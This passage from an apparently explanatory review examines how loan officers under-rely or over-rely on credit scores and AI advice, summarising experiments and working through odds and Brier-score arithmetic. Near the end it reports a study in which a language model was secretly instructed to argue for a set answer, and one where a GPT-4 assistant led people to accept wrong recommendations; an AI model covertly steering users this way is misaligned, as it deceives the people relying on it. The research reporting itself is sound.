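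This is only limited evidence that participants treated economists and chatbots equally. Antoniou scored each participant by subtracting the number of answers they marked incorrect from the number they marked correct. For the mathematical questions, a statistical test showed that the average scores for economists and chatbots differed by less than 1.5 points. Changing one answer from incorrect to correct raises the score by two points, so 1.5 points is three quarters of an answer out of five, or 15 percentage points. A gap of that size in how often loan officers accept good advice would matter a great deal to a lender. For the questions that required judgment, Antoniou found no significant difference but did not test whether any difference was small. Participants also received no feedback during the task, so they had no chance to turn against the chatbots after learning of a mistake.

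Antoniou's model separates two possible sources of aversion. In simplified notation,

aversion = *w* × *b* + *d*

where *b* is how much more able the evaluator believes humans to be, and *d* is how much more the evaluator dislikes approving an algorithm's work. The weight *w* is the precision of the evaluator's prior belief divided by the combined precision of that belief and of the evidence about the answer. If the belief and the evidence are equally precise, *w* is 0.5. If the evidence is nine times as precise, *w* falls to 0.1 and the effect of the belief shrinks by four fifths, but the dislike is as strong as before.

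The model suggests that prejudice about ability should persist in lending. An officer who reads a loan file learns only a little about whether the applicant will repay, whereas someone who checks a sum can see whether it is right. The officer's general opinion of algorithms can therefore greatly influence the decision.

### Half weight and double counting

An officer with no prejudice against algorithms may still combine a score with other evidence badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) studied this problem by varying whether professional radiologists saw an AI's predictions and whether they saw contextual information that the AI did not have. The contextual information improved their performance on average, but the AI's predictions did not.

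The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight, an error called automation neglect. They also wrongly treated the predictions as independent of their own information, although both may have drawn on much of the same evidence. If a radiologist and an AI both react to the same shadow on a scan, their agreement is weaker evidence of disease than two separate signs would be.

A loan shows how each mistake changes a decision. Suppose 10% of applicants of a certain kind default. The odds of default are then 10 to 90, or 0.111. An applicant has a poor score, one that is 2.25 times as common among people who default as among people who repay. The rule for updating is to multiply the odds by this number:

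0.111 × 2.25 = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 correspond to a risk of 0.25 / 1.25, or 20%. The cutoff is 16.7%, so the lender should refuse.

An officer who neglects the score might give it half weight. On the log-odds scale, where evidence adds up, this means adding half the logarithm of 2.25, which is the same as multiplying the odds by the square root of 2.25, or 1.5. Another officer gives the score full weight, then notices a warning sign in the file, such as a late payment, that normally doubles the odds of default. The officer mistakenly counts that payment again, although the model already used it to calculate the score.

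| What the officer does | Odds of default | Estimated risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| gives the score full weight | 0.111 × 2.25 = 0.25 | 20% | refuse |
| gives the score half weight | 0.111 × 1.5 = 0.167 | 14.3% | approve |
| gives full weight and counts the warning sign again | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 33.3% | refuse |
| gives half weight and counts the warning sign again | 0.167 × 2 = 0.333 | 25% | refuse |

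With the earlier figures of 10 earned on a repaid loan and 50 lost on a default, the half-weight officer's approval has an expected profit of 8 − 10 = −2. Double counting does not change the decision here, because the lender should refuse this applicant anyway. But if an applicant's score multiplies the odds of default by only 1.5, the risk is 14.3% and the lender should approve, for an expected profit of about 1.4. An officer who counts the late payment again estimates the risk at 25% and refuses.

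The two mistakes can also cancel out. If the warning sign normally multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2, an officer who gives the score half weight and then counts the sign again gets 0.111 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 0.25, which is the right answer. A lender that checks only final estimates would miss both mistakes, and the officer would still misjudge applicants without a warning sign.

Bank officers can easily count the same evidence twice. An applicant with a payment disruption on record already gets fewer points in SCHUFA's score, so an officer who sees the disruption in the file and marks the applicant down for it counts it again. Often the overlap is only partial. For example, an officer may learn from a conversation that the late payment was due to a divorce, which was information not available to the model. The officer then has to separate the new evidence from what is already in the score,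 usually without knowing exactly what data the model used.

Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless people can correct these mistakes, each case should usually go either to the AI or to a human, and rarely to a human with the AI's help. German banks already do something similar with their traffic light, which leaves only the yellow cases to an analyst. Whether the radiologists' result applies to lending depends partly on how much information a loan officer has that the model doesn't.

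The radiologists gave a computer's advice too little weight, while Skitka's students gave it too much, probably because a radiologist who has studied a scan already has an opinion to defend. The students were busy with a joystick when the instruction appeared, and most had probably formed no view about the gauge. An officer who has interviewed an applicant is more like the radiologists, and one who clears a queue of files late in the day is more like the students.

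### Is it worth checking?

Checking a recommendation takes effort, and the better the algorithm, the less often a check finds a mistake. Dell'Acqua describes this with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a thorough check always reveals the right answer but takes effort equivalent to 0.1. Recruiters who are 85% sure of the algorithm's recommendation expect 0.85 from following it and 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 from checking, so they check. Recruiters who are 95% sure expect 0.95 from following it, so they don't check. As a result, they make the right decision 95% of the time with the better algorithm and 100% of the time with the worse one.

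Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 professional recruiters. Each assessed 44 applications for a software job and decided whom to interview based only on mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a mathematics test in an international survey, so Dell'Acqua knew which decisions were right. Recruiters received their usual hourly rate, on average about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. One group had AI predictions that were always right, a second had predictions that were right about 85% of the time, a third had predictions that were right about 75% of the time, and a fourth had no AI. Recruiters with AI knew how accurate it was and practised with it before the 32 applications that counted.

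All three groups of recruiters with an AI did better than the group without one, and recruiters followed more accurate AI more often. But recruiters with the 75% accurate model made more accurate assessments than those with the 85% accurate model. They also spent more time on each application and opened more of its sections.

This result is less certain than it sounds. Dell'Acqua had planned two measures of accuracy: whether the decision to interview was right, and a ten-point measure that also reflected the recruiter's confidence. Recruiters with the weaker model did better on both, but the difference was statistically significant only on the ten-point measure. They may therefore have differed from the other recruiters more in their confidence than in whom they would have interviewed, and a lender would care most about the yes-or-no decision.

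More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. They did better than less experienced colleagues when using the 75% model, but worse when using the 85% model or the perfect one. Dell'Acqua's explanation is that they were more likely to think for themselves, which improved on a mediocre algorithm but could only do harm when the algorithm was always right.

In Dell'Acqua's model, distrust of an algorithm can be useful. A recruiter who wrongly believes that the 95% algorithm is only 85% reliable will check its recommendations and always get the right answer, because the model assumes that checking reveals the truth. Dell'Acqua accepts that checking is less reliable in practice, and argues that a better algorithm could still make decisions worse over some range. A loan officer's checks are less reliable than the model assumes, because no document in the file shows whether the applicant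 will repay. The officer who gave the score half weight also distrusted it, but had nothing better to use instead, and approved a loan that the lender should have refused.

### A score that made committees decide

A randomised trial in Colombia suggests that an algorithm can also make people work harder. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) describes the trial at BancaMia, a bank that makes small unsecured loans to small businesses. Few of its borrowers have audited accounts, so loan officers collect the information themselves. An officer might estimate a restaurant's sales by counting the tables served at lunchtime and multiplying by the price of a meal. A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two specialists then discusses the application. If the committee cannot decide, it refers the case to a regional manager or sends the officer to collect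 more information, both of which are expensive.

Eight branches tried out a new credit score for four months. When a committee began to discuss an application, a research assistant used a random number generator to choose one of three procedures. The committee worked without the score, saw it at the start, or saw it immediately after making a provisional decision, which it could still change.

Without the score, committees failed to reach a decision on 11% of applications. With either of the other procedures, the share fell by 4.6 percentage points. Referrals to the regional manager fell by almost half, and requests for more information by about a quarter.

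When committees had to make a provisional decision, 75% of the increase in decisions came before anyone had seen the score, and the committees almost never changed their minds afterwards. They had already responded to the prospect of seeing the score, so researchers who counted only changed decisions would wrongly conclude that they ignored it. A provisional decision may also be easier to make because it is not binding, which could explain some of the increase.

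Paravisini and Schoar argue that the score affected the committee members' incentives. Their bonuses did not depend on the score, which used only information that officers had already collected. But a member who exaggerates a friend's prospects risks embarrassment if a poor score appears a minute later. Members nervous about a difficult case may also decide more readily because they can point to the score if the loan goes bad. The trial did not establish which of these motives was at work.

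Whether the committees' decisions improved is less clear. The loans they approved defaulted about equally often with and without the score. Paravisini and Schoar found that defaults fell and profits rose at the eight branches relative to similar ones elsewhere, but they had not chosen the branches at random. The committees rejected only 0.3% of the applications they decided, because officers had already screened out weak applicants. The trial therefore provides little evidence about how people treat a score that recommends refusal.

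The recruiters with the better AI put in less effort, while the committees put in more, perhaps because only the recruiters could copy the algorithm's answer. Their AI answered the exact question they had to answer, whereas BancaMia's score estimated the risk of default and left the committee to decide how much to lend. The committee changed the requested amount in 92% of the loans it approved. Its members also had to defend their views to colleagues. Gsenger and Strle cite studies in which people who expected to justify their decisions checked automated advice more often and made fewer errors.

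### Motives particular to lending

Having to justify a decision can lead people to follow an algorithm instead of making them more careful. Gsenger and Strle describe police officers who follow the patrol route an algorithm recommends because they would otherwise have to explain why they left it. They also report that child welfare workers in Pennsylvania tended to adjust their own risk estimates to match a model's, although they were free to disagree. A bank gives its staff a similar motive to agree with a credit score if they must write a reason every time they override it but not when they follow it.

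Gsenger and Strle expect both automation bias and algorithm aversion in credit scoring. Calculating a score is complex, so employees save mental effort by accepting the result, and they can shift responsibility for an unpopular refusal onto the system. But employees often have to use the system and can do little about a score they consider unjust, which may turn them against it. Gsenger and Strle note that research on attitudes to credit scoring is scarce, so they draw most of these expectations from other fields.

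They also argue that algorithms may be unsuitable for credit decisions because these decisions are not mechanical. This could affect trust too. In an experiment by Lee, which they cite, participants considered algorithms and humans equally trustworthy for mechanical tasks, but trusted algorithms less for tasks that seemed to require human skills, such as hiring. Lending can seem like either kind of task. People who see it as calculating risk have little reason to object to an algorithm, while those who see it as judging character or helping someone in need may want a human to decide.

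An online experiment with 478 Americans varied the purpose of a loan. Half read about a platform where people lend small sums to entrepreneurs for interest, and half about one where people lend without interest to help. After seeing three example projects, all participants used seven-point scales to rate how important empathy and autonomy would be to them in choosing whom to lend to, and to indicate whether they would prefer support from a human or a computer.

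People who read about lending to help rated empathy 0.87 points higher and autonomy 0.33 higher. The preference for human support was 0.28 points stronger for each additional point of empathy and 0.33 stronger for each additional point of autonomy. Multiplying these figures gives an increase in aversion of about 0.24 points through empathy and 0.11 through autonomy, which is fairly small on a seven-point scale.

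The evidence for autonomy is more reliable than the evidence for empathy. The link between empathy and aversion practically disappeared when the researchers left out control variables, such as participants' experience with computer advice. The importance of autonomy also fits with the finding in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. But the participants in the lending experiment lent no money, and nobody compared the loans that a human and a computer would have recommended. A preference for human help may not harm a charitable lender if the human chooses equally well.

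## Does an algorithm judge borrowers better than a loan officer?

Ignoring a credit score is a mistake only if using the score, alone or combined with what the officer knows, would have led to a better decision. So before accusing loan officers of algorithm aversion, it helps to know how well officers and algorithms each judge borrowers on their own.

### Two million car loan applications

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) studies the auto loan experiment mentioned earlier, at a large US lender. The lender buys loans from car dealers, who send a customer's application to several lenders and choose among their bids. Starting in 2013, each application was randomly assigned either to a human underwriter, an employee who decides whether to lend and on what terms, or to an automated system that made both decisions. Jansen and colleagues report that about 2 million applications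 from 4,000 dealerships were randomly assigned, leading to about 140,000 loans.

Loans approved by human underwriters earned an average profit of 26.4% of what the lender had paid for them. Loans approved by the automated system earned 2.7 percentage points more (10.2% in relative terms), and their default rate was 1.6 points lower (6.8%). Their interest rate was also 0.44 points higher, which costs a borrower about $44 a year for every $10,000 owed, so part of the lender's extra profit came from charging borrowers more.

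Only about 19,000 of the loans had reached the end of their original term when the data ended, so Jansen and colleagues estimated the profit on loans still running. They combined several statistical models, trained on more than 15 years of the lender's earlier loans, to predict the chance of default in each month. They also estimated how much the lender would recover after a default, then averaged over all the possible outcomes. Suppose the lender paid 100 for a loan that will bring in 135 in today's money if the borrower repays and 75 if the borrower defaults. With a 20% chance of default, the loan is worth 0.8 × 135 + 0.2 × 75 = 123, a profit of 23%.

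The combined model's predictions are rough. Given one borrower who defaulted and one who did not, it ranked the defaulter as riskier 71% of the time. It might also favour the automated system's loans if both rely on the same facts about borrowers. But the gap in profit was 2.5 points among the 19,000 loans that needed no estimate, so the valuation method cannot explain much of the gap.

A more serious complication is that only about 7% of applications became loans. The lender rejected the other applicants or lost the auction for their loans, so nobody knows how they would have repaid it. Jansen and colleagues count roughly as many loans on each side, so the automated system did not earn its higher profit per loan by lending to far fewer people. However, an underwriter who underestimates an applicant's risk will offer a low rate and probably win the auction. Such mistakes may therefore be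 more common among the loans that humans won than among all the applications they approved.

### Tiers against an equation

The automated system was a fairly simple equation that weighted the borrower's characteristics using a regression on past loans. The human underwriters worked from the lender's guidelines, which sort borrowers into tiers and set an interest rate for each tier. If one tier contains borrowers with default risks from 15% to 25%, the lender charges the riskiest of them too little, even if the underwriter can tell which ones they are. Some of the gap between the system and the underwriters in the experiment may therefore be due to the guidelines rather than human judgment.

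The gap was widest for risky borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest credit scores, the automated system's loans earned 4.1 points more than the humans', compared with 1.9 points in the quarter with the highest. The gap also grew with complexity, which Jansen and colleagues measured by the expected error in predicting default. This counts against automating the easy cases and referring the doubtful ones to a person. But the underwriters at this lender never met the customer, so they had little soft information. A loan officer who talks to applicants might do better.

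### Loan sizes in China

In *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, Liu (2022) studied officers who did have soft information. They worked for a Chinese lender that made unsecured loans, averaging about $8,000, to small businesses. Field staff visited each business, collected its accounts and took photographs. A computer then assigned the application at random to an officer at head office, who could telephone the borrower, relatives or colleagues. All borrowers paid about the same interest rate, so the officer mainly decided whether to lend and how much. The lender had no credit score of its own.

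Liu used more than 30,000 of these loans, made from 2011 to 2015, and trained a machine-learning model on some of them to predict repayment from the hard information. For each month of the remaining loans, Liu reassigned the loan sizes that officers had chosen, giving the largest to the borrowers the model ranked safest. No borrower received more than they had asked for.

Suppose officers lent 60 to a borrower who yields a profit of 25%, 30 to one who yields 15%, and 90 to one who yields nothing. Their total profit is 15 + 4.5 + 0 = 19.5. If the best borrower gets 90, the second 60 and the third 30, the profit is 22.5 + 9 + 0 = 31.5 from the same amount of money.

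In Liu's data, the officers' loans earned 15.6% and the reassigned loans would have earned 21.5%. The second figure comes from a simulation that depends on assumptions about how borrowers would have repaid a larger or smaller loan. The design avoids the problem of unseen outcomes because it only moves money among people who got loans. For the same reason, it cannot show whether the model would have been better at deciding whom to refuse.

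Liu also tested the model without hindsight, training it month by month on past loans only, and it began to outperform the officers in the sixth month. But a simpler model, which added up borrowers' characteristics with fixed weights, would have earned only 13.5%, less than the officers. Many lenders use scores of this simpler kind. An officer at this lender would have had good reason to distrust such a score, but an equation of much the same type outperformed the American underwriters, so research on one algorithm doesn't establish whether officers should follow another.

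### What the officers missed and what they added

Liu studied how 28 officers used hard information by training a separate model to imitate each one. Each officer's decisions depended on 25 to 56 variables, whereas 147 helped to predict repayment. Part of this difference may arise because each imitation model had fewer loans to learn from and could miss weak influences. Officers also tended to treat each fact separately. If a borrower's education matters more in some industries than in others, an officer who gives it the same weight everywhere will misjudge borrowers in both kinds of industry.

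Officers also overreacted to conspicuous bad news, which Liu defined as at least one accounting figure among the worst 5% of all borrowers. Of the borrowers who defaulted, 28.1% had such a figure, compared with 15.8% of those who repaid. Having one therefore multiplies the odds of default by 28.1 / 15.8, or about 1.8, which raises a 10% risk to about 16.5%. Officers reacted as if the risk rose by more than this and lent these borrowers too little. Officers who had handled more applications did no better, and possibly worse.

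However, the same bad news led officers to look for soft information where it was most useful. Liu measured soft information as the part of a decision that the imitation could not predict. If the imitation of an officer predicts a loan of 50,000 yuan and the officer lends 65,000, the extra 15,000 may reflect something the borrower said on the telephone, or the officer's mood. These unexplained differences nevertheless predicted which loans would be profitable, and did so better for borrowers with conspicuous bad news, on whom officers spent 13% more time.

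Liu explains this with a small model. An officer sees an accounting figure *x*, measured as a deviation from normal, and estimates the borrower's quality as *w* × *x*, where *w* is higher if the accounts are more reliable. Suppose *w* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.25, and a telephone call would reveal which. If *x* is −0.4, the two estimates are −0.2 and −0.1, so the call would make little difference. If *x* is −4, they are −2 and −1, and the officer has a good reason to call. In general, a call that costs *C* is worthwhile when *x*² times the variance of *w* is greater than *C*.

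So the officers had information that the model lacked, but they still earned less than the model would have. Soft information also doesn't always help. Campbell's study linked it to worse loans when officers were busy, when they had previously worked in sales, and when the officer and borrower were both men.

Lenders that rely on algorithms may also shift lending away from borrowers whom they can judge only with soft information. Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Adoption Might Affect Bank Lending*, found that banks that use AI more intensively tend to have higher returns and a higher share of problem loans, and that small businesses receive a shrinking share of their lending. These are associations, so AI may not be the cause. Higher returns also do not necessarily mean that a bank chooses safer borrowers.

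### Half the branches of an African bank

*Credit Scoring vs. Expert Judgment* (Gietzen, 2017) describes a trial at an African bank that lends to very small businesses. From May to August 2015, the bank used a credit score at half of its 28 branches, chosen at random. Officers at the other branches still visited each business, estimated its income and debts, and took the case to a committee. The score used only credit bureau records. It gave each application a traffic-light color, like the system in German banks, and orange applications went through the old procedure.

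At branches with the score, the rejection rate was 6 percentage points higher than at the other branches, and the share of borrowers who ever fell more than 30 days behind was 3.2 points higher. That share was a little over a fifth at the other branches. Gietzen notes that the difference in late payment is not statistically significant and concludes that the score selected borrowers about as well as the officers did. But the result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 9, which would be a serious deterioration.

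The trial also kept some human judgment. Staff could override the system with management's approval, and they rejected only 37% of the applications that received a red light. Some applications received a red light because the records wrongly showed old loans as unpaid. The trial therefore compares officers who had no score with officers who had one and often disregarded it.

The branches without the score offer a more direct test, because the system calculated recommendations for them that nobody saw. It would have rejected 1,728 of their applications. Officers approved 1,533 of these, and 27.3% of the borrowers fell more than 30 days behind. Most did not, so most of these rejections would probably have been wrongful. Still, the red light did carry some information, since at the branches that used the score, loans approved despite a red light were 5.4 percentage points more likely to fall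 behind than loans approved with a green one. Whether the bank should have refused them depends on how much a late borrower costs it, and it can afford many late borrowers because it charges an average interest rate of about 64% a year.

Gietzen argues for the score mainly because it saves money. On a $600 loan, the bank's operating costs are about $155 under Gietzen's assumptions, and scoring saves a tenth of that, or $15. The fee for the score and the profit lost on additional rejections come to about $5 if the bank normally makes 7% on a loan. The bank therefore gains about $10 if repayment does not get worse. If the share of late borrowers really rose by 9 points, losing about a fifth of each additional late loan would cancel the gain. A bank can reasonably adopt a score that is no more accurate than its officers, but then an officer who disagrees with the score is as likely to be right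 as the score is.

### When the better judge is wrong

An algorithm that is clearly better overall may still be wrong in many of the cases where an officer disagrees with it. In the car loan experiment, each application received only one decision, so Jansen and colleagues could compare averages but could not see where the algorithm and an officer would have disagreed.

In the earlier example of 100 applications, the algorithm was right about 80 and the officer about 70, and they disagreed about 30. With the same totals of 80 and 70, they could disagree less often or more often. If the officer is right only about applicants whom the algorithm also judges correctly, they disagree about 10, and the algorithm is right every time. If both are right about 50, the algorithm alone about 30 and the officer alone about 20, they disagree about 50. An experiment that randomly assigns applications to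 the algorithm or the officer gives the same result in both cases. But the lender has much to gain in the second case, and nothing in the first, from an officer who can tell which disagreements the algorithm gets wrong.

The averages may also change with the economy. Khoei, an economist at the University of Kentucky, studied US car loans during the COVID-19 pandemic and found that default rates on loans decided automatically rose substantially relative to those decided by humans. The relative increase was largest among riskier borrowers, the group for which the automated system had the largest advantage in the earlier experiment. A model trained on ordinary years has no data on how a sudden shutdown affects people's incomes.

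### Bad judgment or bad incentives?

Human underwriters may also make poor loans knowingly. The car lender restricted high-risk borrowers' loans that exceeded 125% of the car's value, or $12,500 on a car worth $10,000. Above that limit, an underwriter needed an exception and had to charge more, which made it harder to win the auction. Just below the limit, Jansen and colleagues found a cluster of human-underwritten loans to risky borrowers at low interest rates. In that range, the automated system's advantage in profit grew to 7.5 points, and its loans were 8 points less likely to default within three years.

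Indarte (2021), in a discussion of *Rise of the Machines*, notes that underwriters earned an average of $41 per contract, plus quarterly pay that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter who expects a loan to lose the lender $200 may still approve it to earn the $41. That underwriter has judged the borrower correctly but acted against the lender's interest, and a more accurate score would not prevent this.

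Jansen and colleagues attribute the humans' weaker results to these conflicts of interest and to the difficulty of analysing complex loans. Indarte questions whether these explanations are separate, since complex loans may be easier to manipulate, and suggests testing whether humans outperform the machine at maximising their own pay.

Incentives are a less likely explanation in China, where officers did not recruit borrowers and their bonuses depended on the revenue from their loans. Liu points out that these officers lent too little to good borrowers, which they would not have done if they only wanted to lend more, but Liu cannot be certain what they were trying to achieve. Incentives also matter when officers and algorithms work together. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in *The Value of Man in AI + Man* that officers who decide with an AI's recommendation add less profit where their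 interests conflict with the lender's.

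## Do people rely on a risk score more when it is accurate?

To get the most from a score, an officer has to judge how accurate the model is overall and spot the applicants it is likely to get wrong. Green and Chen's *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019) describes an experiment that tested both abilities in lay people.

### Forty loans and a model

The lending half of the experiment had 732 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each read short profiles of 40 real loans from Lending Club, an American online lender, and estimated the chance of default in steps of 10 percentage points. The profiles gave seven facts, such as the applicant's income and the loan's interest rate, and Green and Chen had trained a model on the same seven. Green and Chen knew the outcomes of all 300 loans they used, 26% of which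 had ended in default.

One group saw only the borrowers' profiles, and another also saw the model's estimate. Four more groups saw both, with one change each. The first of these four had an answer form already filled in with the model's estimate. The second gave their own estimate before seeing the model's. The third saw which facts had raised or lowered the model's estimate, and the fourth learned after each answer whether the borrower had defaulted.

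Green and Chen measured accuracy with the Brier score:

accuracy = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. An estimate of 20% therefore scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if they default. Participants received a bonus based on this score, so honest estimates paid best. In the other half of the experiment, 1,156 people judged how likely criminal defendants were to miss court or be arrested again if released before trial.

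| What participants saw | Loans | Pretrial release |
|---|---|---|
| profiles only | 0.757 | 0.750 |
| profiles and the model's estimate | 0.802 | 0.774 |
| the same, after giving their own estimate | 0.813 | 0.782 |
| the model's estimate, then the outcome of each case | 0.779 | 0.751 |
| (the model alone) | 0.823 | 0.803 |

People assessed loans more accurately when they saw the model's estimate, however it was shown, but no group was as accurate as the model. In pretrial cases, people who learned the outcomes did no better than people without a model.

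The improvement on loans looks smaller when compared with a simple rule. Someone who always answered 30% without reading a profile would average 1 − (0.26 × 0.7² + 0.74 × 0.3²) = 0.806, slightly more than the group that saw the profiles and the model's estimate. Much of the model's help may therefore have come from showing people roughly how common default is. The results from the group that gave their own estimates first fit this explanation. Even their first estimates averaged 0.799, and these improved sharply after participants had seen the model's answer for a single loan.

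### Could they tell when it was right?

Green and Chen asked participants how confident they were and how accurate they thought the model was. Each participant judged a different set of 40 loans, so the model did better for some people than for others. On loans, participants' confidence did not rise with their own accuracy in any group, and their ratings of the model did not rise with its accuracy. In two groups, those with the pre-filled form and those who estimated first, more confident participants did worse, and participants who rated the model higher had tended to see it perform worse.

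Most participants never learned which borrowers defaulted, so they could not judge the model's accuracy. The group that did learn this could not judge it either.

Green and Chen tested whether people relied on the model more when it was accurate. They measured reliance with a version of the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first estimate toward the model's. For participants who gave no first estimate, they used the average answer of people without the model. On loans, only the group that saw explanations relied on the model more when it was more accurate. In the other four groups, reliance had no clear relationship with accuracy. On pretrial cases, the explanation group and two others relied on the model less when it was more accurate, so the positive result on loans may be due to chance.

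The task may have been impossible, because the profiles contained only information the model had already used. Participants therefore had little basis for guessing which borrowers' outcomes would differ from its estimates. By the rational standard of Guo and colleagues, they would probably have done best to copy the model's estimate almost every time. Their clearest mistake on loans was to give the model too little weight overall. A loan officer who has information the model did not use, such as a letter, is in a different position, which the experiment did not test.

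Green and Chen's third test, of fairness, covered only the pretrial cases, because the loan data did not record race. When the model's estimate was higher than the estimate made by people without the model, participants who saw the plain estimate gave it a weight of 0.50 for black defendants and 0.12 for white defendants. Green and Chen (2020), in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, later reported this bias in all settings, although they could not have measured it with the loan data.

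### A score that made people more cautious

A model can also change people's decisions without changing how much they believe it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) asked 1,100 lay people to consider applications for government home improvement loans. These loans are for people with low incomes who cannot get affordable credit from banks, so participants had to weigh the risk of default against the good a loan might do. About a quarter of participants estimated each applicant's risk of default, and the rest approved or refused the applications. About half of each group saw a model's estimate of that risk.

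The model lowered the average estimate of risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and made the estimates more accurate. The refusal rate did not fall, although people should refuse fewer applicants if they think them safer. It went from 22.1% to 23.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

In Green and Chen's simulation, refusals would have fallen to 14.9% if participants had lowered their estimates of risk but otherwise decided as before. When the simulation also included the change in how participants made decisions, refusals came to 23.2%. Green and Chen describe this gap of 8.3 percentage points as the model reducing government aid by 8.3%. The actual number of approvals hardly changed, so the reduction is relative to what a better estimate of risk could have achieved.

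Participants with the model were much less willing to accept risk. When they thought an applicant had a 30% chance of default, they refused 18.8% of the time, compared with 8.7% for participants without the model.

The model changed both the probability of default and the cutoff in the formula for approving a loan, so this is neither over-reliance nor under-reliance on a prediction. Suppose an officer puts an applicant's risk at 30% and refuses anyone above 35%, and so would approve the loan. The model estimates 20%, and the officer accepts this completely, which is a weight of advice of 1. But seeing a risk figure also makes the officer worry more about default and refuse anyone above 15%. The officer now turns down an applicant who seems safer than before. This can happen even if the model's estimate is perfectly accurate. A manager who saw only the refusal would probably conclude that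 the officer had ignored the model.

Participants who saw the model's estimates became more cautious, yet expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. At a commercial lender, such a change would undermine the cutoff that managers had chosen, and the staff might not notice.

Ordinary under-reliance could also explain why refusals did not fall. Different people made the estimates and the decisions, and only those who estimated risk earned a bonus for accuracy, so those who made the decisions may have paid less attention to the model. They did not ignore it altogether, since applicants whose estimated risk fell most tended to see a more favourable change in their chances of approval than other applicants did.

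### Ten rounds with the same AI

Perhaps people need practice with a model before they can judge it. Luong, Kumar and Lang (2021), in *Human-Machine Collaborative Decision-making in Organizations*, gave 63 business students ten rounds of ten Lending Club loans, half of which had turned out badly. In each round, the students decided alone, saw an AI's recommendations and decided again. They then learned how the loans had performed and how often they and the AI had been right. A correct decision earned 20 cents, rejecting a good loan earned nothing and approving a bad one cost 40 cents.

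For 28 students, the AI was right 80% of the time. For the other 35, it was right 60% of the time and favoured applicants randomly labelled "orange" over those labelled "purple". It refused 60% of the good purple applicants but only 20% of the good orange ones, and its errors on bad applicants also favoured the orange group.

Students with the weaker AI refused about 28% of good applicants and approved about 33% of bad ones, while the AI itself made each mistake 40% of the time. Students with the better AI made these mistakes about 27% and 24% of the time, compared with 20% for their AI. In the last five rounds, students with the weaker AI made $4,546 more per round for an imaginary lender than the AI would have made alone, while those with the better AI made $2,395 less than theirs would have. Both groups had improved relative to their AI since the first five rounds.

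Luong and colleagues conclude that people can learn to work with a flawed AI. An earlier loan experiment by Luong, Kumar and Lang (2020) found that people and an AI together could outperform either alone under the right conditions. The students in the later experiment reported less trust in the weaker AI, so they did notice something. But someone who mostly followed their own judgment, and was right about 70% of the time, would also outperform an AI that was 60% accurate and do worse than one that was 80% accurate.

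The improvement over time is uncertain too. Everyone seems to have judged the same loans in the same rounds, and average profits differed by up to $39,000 between rounds. The AI may simply have done worse on the later loans.

All the students received feedback, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of feedback from that of practice. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, though with reasoning questions instead of loans. Participants discussed a series of questions with a language model that was secretly instructed to argue for a particular answer. When they learned the correct answer after each conversation, they came to accept the model's advice 67% of the time if it was always right and 21% of the time if it was always wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so practice alone did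 not teach them which model to believe.

A language model can also make people more willing to accept bad advice about loans. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) asked 306 people to judge ten loan applications each, first alone and then with recommendations from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Some participants saw only the recommendations. Others could also question an assistant based on GPT-4, which explained the recommendations but did not make them.

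When participants were right at first and the AI was wrong, those who saw only the recommendation kept their answer 57% of the time, compared with 11% for those who also had the assistant. When participants were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 35% of the time without the assistant and 48% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Each person saw only about three wrong recommendations, so these averages are rough. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 62% without the assistant and 63% with it.

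### Why rare defaults are hard to learn from

Feedback helped participants in Jones and colleagues' experiment, but in Green and Chen's experiment, people who received it did worse than people who saw only the model's estimate. The results may differ because a reasoning question has a correct answer, so a single result shows whether the advice was right, whereas a borrower's default does not show that a 10% risk estimate was wrong.

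If a borrower has a 20% chance of default, answering 20% earns an average of 0.84 and answering 0% earns 0.80. Many of Green and Chen's participants seem to have missed this. After they learned the first outcome, they gave more extreme answers, as if they had to guess whether each borrower would default rather than estimate the chance. In the loan task, answers of 0% became 2.8 times as common.

When defaults are rare, an officer needs to see many loans to tell a good model from a bad one. Suppose two models each estimate that 5% of a group of applicants will default. The first is right, but 10% of the second model's group will default. After 50 loans, an officer should expect two or three defaults with the first model and five with the second. But about 10% of officers with the first model will see five or more defaults, and about 11% of those with the second will see two or fewer. Half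 of the loans in the experiment by Luong and colleagues defaulted, as did 26% of those in Green and Chen's, so neither experiment shows how people learn when defaults are this rare.

When defaults are rare, a useful warning can also look like a bad one. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 applicants would default. A model flags 40 of them, but also 95 of the 950 who would repay. Of the 135 applicants it flags, only 40, or about 30%, would default. People who hear that the model catches 80% of defaulters may expect a much higher figure because they forget how few applicants default, an error psychologists call base-rate neglect. An officer who approves flagged applicants will see about 70% of them repay and may decide the model is useless. Yet if the lender's cutoff is a 16.7% chance of default, it should refuse these applicants unless something else in the file favours them.

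A model can have a similar problem if one outcome is much more common in its training data than in the population it will judge. The FDIC's method, for example, starts with equal numbers of good and bad accounts, so the model treats default and repayment as equally common. If 5% of real applicants default, the modeler has to multiply the model's odds of default by 5/95. Without that correction, the model would estimate a 50% risk for an applicant whose true risk is 5%.

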